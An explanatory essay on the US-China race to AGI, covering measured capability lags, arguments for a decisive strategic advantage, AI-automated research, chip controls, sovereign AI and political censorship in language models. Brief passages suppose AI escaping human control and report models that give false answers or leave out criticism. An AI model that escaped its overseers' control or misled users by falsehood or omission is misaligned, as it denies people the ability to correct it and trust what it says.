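# The race to AGI as a contest over cognition and control

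## The competitors, the goal and the size of the lead

The race to AGI is the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The front-runners are a handful of American and Chinese companies, and many politicians and commentators count the two governments as competitors too. Some competitors see AGI as a short step on the way to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

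Calling this a race frames the situation in a way that affects who counts as a player, what seems to be at stake and which responses seem sensible. A race has rivals and a winner, and anyone who slows down loses ground. One could also describe the same companies and models as a market or a hazardous industry, and different policies would then seem sensible.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. It needs a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Some developers release open-weight models, which means anyone can download the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model. Others keep their models closed and sell access to them.

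### No agreed finish line

AGI has no agreed test. Terms such as "most intellectual work" and "skilled people" are vague enough that two observers could disagree about whether the same system had ended the race. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among its experts, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

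Nobody can say with any confidence how far the leader is from AGI, but people can roughly measure how far behind its competitors are.

### Two contests under one name

"The AI race" can mean a contest among companies for customers, investors, researchers and chips. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI. The strongest Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax also compete.

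The race to AGI can also mean a contest between the United States and China. The governments take part mainly through what they fund, permit and block, because private companies train most of the leading models. OpenAI overtaking Google would not change the national contest, because both companies are American.

The gaps between the competitors also vary. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single Capabilities Index, which sets OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, Meta's Muse Spark 155, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 152. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the four American companies were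 within roughly four months of one another, and Moonshot was about twice as far from the top as Meta. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, and newer models have since replaced all of these. Still, on those numbers, the leading American developer's closest competitors were other American companies. That matters for any argument that China forces American companies to hurry.

The two sides are far apart in revenue. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, but adjusting for this would not close the gap.

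Five events recur in most accounts of how the race began:

- In July 2017 China's government published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the target of leading the world in AI by 2030.
- In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and competitors brought out chatbots of their own.
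- In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose performance and low cost startled the American industry.
- In July 2025 the Trump administration, by then one of many voices in Washington telling the race story, published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

What China wants from AI is a separate matter, and its 2030 target does not settle it.

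### The American lead in months

Analysts usually express the lead as time. They take the trailing side's best model, find the last date on which the leading side had nothing better, and count the months since.

Epoch AI has measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of its index came from the United States, and the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never smaller than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken o3, which OpenAI released in April of that year.

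That last point no longer holds. In the May 2026 scores, Kimi K2.6 is more than four points above o3, slightly above GPT-5 and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, so it was somewhere between five and eight months behind at release. This estimate is rough, because Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, but there is no sign in it that the average lag had shrunk sharply by the spring.

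#### Open against closed

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found a smaller gap. The best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

The gap between open and closed models compares models by how they are released, so it differs from the gap between China and the United States, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American and open, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is Chinese and closed. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, as several American companies do, the national gap could shrink while the open-closed gap grew.

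The four-month estimate also depends on a generous rule. Epoch re-estimated its index many times on resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs, so only a clearly worse model failed the test. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. A cruder calculation gives about seven months, since the average gap was 8 points and the frontier advances 14 points a year. Much of the difference between "four months behind" and "seven months behind" may therefore come from how the lag is calculated.

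Epoch gives two reasons why even its own estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the index omits them.

#### One skill at a time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap in a single field, cyberattack. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

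The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. AISI also ran both models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against drawing any conclusion about other abilities. These tests can't show whether a country that is four months behind in hacking is a year behind in biology, or ahead in it.

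CAISI (2026) tests more areas, and its results show how much the measured gap depends on who picks the tests. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the American frontier by about eight months across cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, and 46% to 79% on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles.

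CAISI is hardly neutral. The AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as a key part of its parent agency's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its findings on cyber skills agree with the British ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Overall, it rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a general lag of about six months.

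#### The dispute over Kimi K3

A week after that assessment, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the press announced that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied mainly on rankings by the evaluator Arena. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means programming what a user sees on the screen. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also concluded that the lead was gone. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his view that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months.

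The two governments' testers then assessed Kimi K3 together, however, and found that it trailed the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 was still plainly an advance, since it beat GLM-5.2 and completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten. The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills.

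These findings can all be true, because a model can write web pages as well as the best American systems and be much worse at breaking into computers. They therefore don't support a claim about a single lead. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the claim that the gap in performance has "effectively closed". In the same year, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. Where the two disagree about general ability, the private tests deserve more weight, since a developer cannot easily prepare for questions it has never seen.

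Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the compute behind GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 still scored within two points of GPT-5. Better engineering might explain how the followers stay so close, and so might distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Axios notes that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling its models on an industrial scale, and that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smuggling. If the accusation is right, the small gap is weaker evidence that China can take the lead, because copying helps a follower keep up much more than it helps it get ahead. American companies have since released GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which Axios mentioned in July as systems still to come.

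The newest figures again each cover a single skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Neither result is a sign that the gap is vanishing.

#### What a month is worth

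A lag in months does not show how much ability the leader gained in that time, which matters far more to anyone defending a hospital's network. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. But in April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever recorded. On one test of writing exploits, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

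Price can matter more than either. At list prices, a full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government or company that wants to run a good model on its own machines may accept one that is less capable than the best from California, so a Chinese developer can win that customer even if its models are several months behind.

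## Why general intelligence is treated as the prize

A lead of a few months is worth very little in most industries, but governments and AI companies worry about one in AI because they think AGI could do the research that produces better AI. Whoever had AGI first might then improve it so fast that nobody else could catch up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this prize its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He thought the odds of anyone gaining one depended heavily on how long AI took to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days, the front-runner would probably finish before its closest rival had begun, whereas over decades several projects would probably go through the change together and none would dominate.

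### The argument in five steps

1. A company that has trained an AI as capable as a skilled worker can run many copies of it at once. It needs enough chips and electricity for them all, and the work has to be of a kind that many copies can share.
2. The copies speed up AI research. This works if a shortage of researchers is what holds research back. It works much less well if the bottleneck is chips, slow experiments or good judgment about what to try.
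3. The lead grows, because the company that automates its research first improves faster than rivals who still depend on people. Those rivals must also be unable to copy, buy or steal the results.
4. The leader turns better AI into economic, cyber and military power. AI would have to get from data centres into factories and armies quickly, unless hacking alone is enough. It would also have to obey its owner.
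5. The winner makes its position permanent. It would have to keep every rival from reaching the same level, and be willing to do whatever that took.

The argument fails if any step fails. Someone who thought each step 80% likely, given the ones before it, would give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance of being right. The 80% figure is invented, but it helps explain why the argument sways people who have doubts about it. A one-in-three chance that a rival will permanently dominate the world is reason enough for a government to hurry.

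In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted each of these steps. He expected vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, inventing new weapons day and night. He wrote that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", and that a few months might be enough if AI improved explosively.

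Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, where he wrote only that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones. A year later, in an essay quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it. In September 2026 he agreed with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bessent had just said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", as The Straits Times reported in *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Amodei argued that Chinese projects would take risks with unsafe AI that American companies were trying to prevent,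 and that even if nothing went wrong, they could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

Many people want America to lead in AI but don't believe all five steps. In *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told TIME that most people in the administration thought the idea of a self-improvement explosion was overblown and unlikely to come true. They wanted to be ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons, but those reasons alone don't make general intelligence a single prize. Aschenbrenner concedes that a country can fall behind in hypersonic missiles or stealth and make up for it elsewhere. He thinks AI is different mainly because it could speed up every other technology, including itself.

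### How much AI speeds up AI research

The evidence for a speed-up comes mostly from the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He had already claimed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also reported in September that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings made by its own models.

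OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a human to step in.

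Writing code is only part of research, so a company can automate nearly all of its coding and gain less than one might expect. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 64% as long, so research is a little over one and a half times as fast.

There is little independent evidence on how well AI does the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

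Epoch AI's index doesn't show a sudden break either. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's trend of 14. If research did speed up in the summer, the effect may not have reached released models yet.

Even a large speed-up might not sustain itself. If each new generation of AI doubles the amount of research a company can do in a month, progress keeps accelerating only while each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. If each one takes three times as much work, progress slows down even though AI is doing most of the research. The companies' figures on code and tasks aren't enough to tell which of these is happening.

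Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei said in November that AI could not yet build its own successor without people, but might be able to soon. He takes the prospect seriously enough to propose a speed limit on full self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). On present evidence, AI does speed up AI research, though nobody outside the companies can check by how much, and a self-sustaining loop is still a forecast.

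### Whether the lead grows

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer with a four-month lead has models that can complete tasks twice as long as its rival's models can. A seven-month lead makes the tasks about 3.4 times as long (2^(7/4)).

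This is only an illustration, because the doubling time comes from METR's tasks, most of which involve software, while the lags in months come from other tests. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't twice as powerful militarily or economically.

Still, the example is useful for seeing what a lead does over time. Say the leader can complete 16-hour tasks and the follower 8-hour ones:

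| | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| A year later, if both double every four months | 128 hours | 64 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| A year later, if the leader doubles every three months | 256 hours | 64 hours | 4 | 8 months |

When both sides improve at the same rate, the follower can do everything the leader could do four months ago. Each advantage the leader gains lasts only four months. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader immediately uses it to do something the follower can't undo four months later, or if being ahead makes the leader improve faster, as in the last row.

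China's lag has not grown like that so far. Most general estimates for 2026 are still close to the earlier average of seven months. One reason is that Chinese developers can distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and read what American researchers publish. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work.

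Theft could close the gap faster. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal the parameters of the first automated AI researcher. China could then start its own round of self-improvement, and might finish first if it took fewer precautions. This is awkward for his argument, because a lead that a rival can steal is a poor basis for permanent dominance. He concludes that the companies should lock down their laboratories.

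Someone who expects the lead to compound could reply that Chinese developers rely on American companies releasing their best models to keep up. A company whose AI was doing its research could keep that AI to itself, so rivals couldn't use it or distil it. ChinaTalk makes the related point that delaying releases would give Chinese developers less to follow.

A second reply concerns compute. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that its research lead of a few months matters less. Once AI does the research, a country with more chips in effect has more researchers and can run more experiments at once. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* similarly calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, while admitting that Chinese developers are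 not far behind on model intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cites an analysis that puts the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while competing American companies could not. Even if five American companies split their country's compute equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. Compute is therefore a better reason to expect a growing lead than anything in the record of the past three years. But this reasoning holds only if AI can turn chips into research progress without much human help, and if American export controls remain effective.

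### From a better model to national power

Aschenbrenner's main example of technology deciding a war is the Gulf War of 1991. By his account, the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks but had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. It destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal at least ten ordinary years, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

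By the same arithmetic, America's actual lead of seven months would equal about six years of ordinary military progress, or a little more, which is far smaller than the gap between the coalition and Iraq. Aschenbrenner answers that if AI began rapidly improving itself, a few months could separate human-level AI from something far beyond it. The military claim therefore depends on the same self-sustaining loop, for which the evidence is still thin.

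China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would overcome them. Better sensors would find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down. A government planning such an attack would also need to be almost certain of success, since a handful of surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities.

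Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects to a more basic gap in the reasoning. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he quotes Amodei's warning about China and asks how an advantage in models becomes military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and soldiers who can use them, and a high benchmark score supplies none of these. He also asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and phones.

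Bauschard thinks a Chinese lead could do harm. He would count it as a serious strategic advantage if China could launch cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could neither detect nor repair. But that would be a gap in a particular ability, and Amodei's passage doesn't identify one. Amodei had been somewhat more specific in January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that he listed autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI strategist that he called a "virtual Bismarck". The list covers what a state might do with AI, but not how many months ahead the state would have to be.

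Bauschard also makes a weaker complaint, that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but then assumes Chinese AI will obey Beijing. The passage Bauschard quotes covers both cases, because Amodei's first worry about a Chinese lead is that China would mishandle dangerous AI.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues against treating the first inventor as the winner. He studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which are useful in almost every industry. He found that the countries that gained most were those that spread the technology through their whole economy, which took decades and many ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late 19th century, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because machine tools and the skills to use them spread more widely through American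 industry. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread further through the rest of the economy. If AI follows the same pattern, a country would gain more by training people to use it than by building the best model seven months early.

The obvious reply to Ding is that AGI could do the work of adoption itself. People had to learn how to rebuild factories around electric motors, but an AI that works like a skilled employee could learn a company's procedures by itself, and its owner could copy it into another company the next day. Parrack applies this argument to compute, saying that a country with more chips can run more AI workers across its economy and, if necessary, its military. AGI of this kind would considerably weaken Ding's historical comparison, though adoption would still depend on building power stations and persuading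 cautious institutions such as hospital boards.

Hacking needs even less adoption. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems, even before wide deployment, might be able to shut down an enemy's armed forces. Of all the routes from a model to power, this is the hardest to dismiss. But American models were already months ahead of the best Chinese open-weight ones at cyberattack in July 2026, and this did not give the United States anything resembling dominance over China. Proponents would fairly answer that no existing model is AGI, but then their case for a decisive lead rests on abilities that nobody has yet seen.

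### What the winner would do next

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year or two before China. The news would show every other country that AGI was possible and give them all a reason to hurry. The United States could hack or bomb their projects, buy China off by sharing the technology, or just enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out the drastic options, and if they don't, the lead runs out. Asking the AGI for a plan doesn't help if the government has already refused to carry out the only plans that would work.

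Gwern draws a parallel with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders carried on after it became clear that Germany had no serious rival programme. The United States then had the world's only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. Gwern grants that an attack might have preserved American supremacy, but the United States was never going to launch one.

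Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. He wants America and its allies to use their lead to impose safety rules on everyone else, and to offer the peaceful benefits of superintelligence to countries that agree not to build dangerous versions. He thinks the United States did this with nuclear technology, but the dates don't fit very well. By the time the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States had negotiated the treaty with the Soviet Union, its rival, when each could destroy the other.

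He would also use a lead for safety. The leader might stop for six months in the middle of the explosion to make sure it could trust its systems. That would leave 18 months of a two-year lead, but only one month of a seven-month lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead. The leader also can't use the months it spends on caution to pull further ahead.

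Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for permanence concerns dictatorship. Robot soldiers and police would never mutiny, and near-perfect lie detection would find dissenters before they could organise. That might well keep a ruler in power at home, but it would not stop a foreign country from building its own superintelligence. The ruler would still need to conquer or sabotage every rival, which raises Gwern's question again.

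Supporters of the race have a good reply to Gwern. They don't need a plan for victory if their aim is to deny victory to somebody worse. Amodei's position is close to this, as he wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Bauschard also accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves and deter attack. But defence and deterrence require staying close to China in the abilities that matter, which is a more modest goal than a decisive lead.

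Chinese leaders can apply the defensive argument too. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. A larger American lead would make Americans safer only if China didn't respond in this way.

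Gwern also asks who the "you" in these plans is. In May 2026 the four leading American companies were only a few months apart. If a lead of that size were enough to dominate all rivals, the winning company would dominate the other three, and perhaps the US government as well. Calling that an American victory assumes that Washington would control the company and that the company would control its AI.

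## Three kinds of control: over the technology, over thought and over the systems

People who say that America or China must control AI can mean three things. They may mean control over the technology, which covers chips, data centres, models and the power to decide who uses them. They may mean control over thought, since a country whose AI answers the world's questions could influence what the world believes. Or they may mean control over the systems themselves, so that the AI does what its owner wants and the owner can correct it or shut it down.

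Gaining one kind of control can mean losing another. A Chinese company that publishes its model's parameters gives up most of its power over who uses the model, but every copy may keep the model's political limits. A government that puts AI in charge of its defences may gain power over a rival but lose power over its own weapons.

### Control over the technology

The United States restricts chip exports mainly through licences. A company that wants to sell a chip above a set level of performance to a Chinese buyer needs permission from the Commerce Department, which can refuse or attach conditions. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because factories in Taiwan and elsewhere use American software and equipment. But once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, the US government can't easily take it back, and it may go on working for years.

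Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a customer or a whole country almost at once, and the developer's government may be able to order it to do so. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, whatever the developer or its government later decides.

These levers work only on people who depend on the technology, and using them gives those people a reason to stop depending on it. This helps explain why American policy on chips has wavered. Supporters of selling to China argue that Chinese companies will stay reliant on American chips if they can buy them, whereas a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei. Opponents answer that the chips would be used to train China's best models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that the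 US government has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

These means of control also worry America's friends. European, Canadian, Japanese and Korean institutions increasingly rely on American models, and Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, argues that an American president could change the terms of access at any time. The fear has some basis. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland and India, with only 18 partners exempt. The Trump administration scrapped it in May, before companies had to comply, but those governments now knew that Washington had been prepared to limit their supply of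 chips.

Rohozinski goes further and claims that every tightening of chip controls strengthens the case for DeepSeek. His main evidence is an analogy with cryptocurrency, which spread in poorer countries partly because sanctions and cautious Western banks had shut people out of the dollar system. The analogy shows that people look for substitutes when they lose access, but not how many governments have chosen Chinese AI for that reason. Export controls could also both slow the training of Chinese models and make customers elsewhere more eager to use them.

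#### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is AI that a country builds or runs under its own control, so that no foreign company or government can cut it off. Switzerland released one of the most complete examples, a fully open model called Apertus, in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on a national supercomputer with text in more than 1,000 languages. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also have sovereign AI programmes.

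Few countries can afford to be independent at every level of the technology. The Swiss supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, so Switzerland controls the model but still needs American hardware to train the next one. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, but most of it was private money, and large sums came from Emirati and Canadian investors. Rohozinski cites an estimate that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. By his figures, Canada has roughly a tenth of the world's top AI researchers but attracts less than 2% of the venture capital.

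Adapting somebody else's open-weight model is cheaper. Researchers in Montreal further trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 20 African languages. Alibaba can't withdraw the result, so in that respect it is more secure than a subscription to a better American model. Its users still depend on Alibaba for the next version, unless they find another model to build on. The adapted model may also retain the political limits of the original.

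Rohozinski thinks, for example, that a foreign government that asks an American model how exposed its country is to American sanctions has handed over part of its own statecraft. The same goes for a company outside China that uses a Chinese model to assess the risks of its Chinese suppliers. Even if nobody ever cuts off the service, its users have to wonder whose interests shaped the answer.

### Control over thought

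Cognitive sovereignty is the ability of a person or nation to think and decide without depending on AI systems that others control. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) uses the term mainly to discuss a danger of assistants that remember their users. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns someone's goals and habits, so that person loses more by switching to a competitor without that knowledge. The company that holds the memory could then nudge its users' preferences, or even alter what the assistant remembers about them. If millions of people in one country relied on a foreign assistant, Brcic argues, these nudges could together change how the country votes or sees itself.

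Brcic measures none of this and lists the cost of switching assistants among the things researchers still need to measure. His example of mass manipulation is Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target political advertisements, but there is little evidence that those advertisements changed many votes. His argument about dependence is more convincing, since companies already find it difficult to replace ordinary business software.

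His remedies include rights to move one's memory data to another provider and to see what the assistant has stored, and alliances of small countries to bargain with large companies. He also wants large powers to keep their citizens' memory data within their borders. This would protect a country's cognitive sovereignty from foreign companies, but it might weaken that of its citizens, because their own government could more easily demand the data.

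#### The values that models carry

China's government regulates what AI may tell the public. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. The rules also forbid content that incites subversion or separatism, or that harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before it opens to the public. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

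The US government has made a narrower demand. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its main example of a dogma that models should not favour was diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that ignores the order can still sell its model to everyone except the federal government, whereas a Chinese company that fails its assessment can't lawfully open its service to the Chinese public. Even so, a developer might find it easier to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate one for the government.

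In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared models without assuming that any was neutral, because neutrality is hard to define. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a fresh conversation, each model then rated how favourable each of its own descriptions was. Answers in English, French and Spanish leaned towards progressive pluralism, and those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian towards conservative nationalism. Models also differed by region of origin, and American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values.

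The title of that study claims a little more than the study can prove, because some of the slant may be unintended. A developer's home region affects its training text, the languages it supports and the rules it has to follow, and Buyl and colleagues say that these are hard to separate.

Refusals are better evidence of deliberate limits. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also sometimes gave false answers, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

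Chinese training text can't easily explain all of this. Asking in English reduced the refusals, but the language made much less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. Pan and Xu say their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

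Censorship can also be harder to notice than a refusal, since someone who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many answers that left out criticism or adopted the state's framing. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience.

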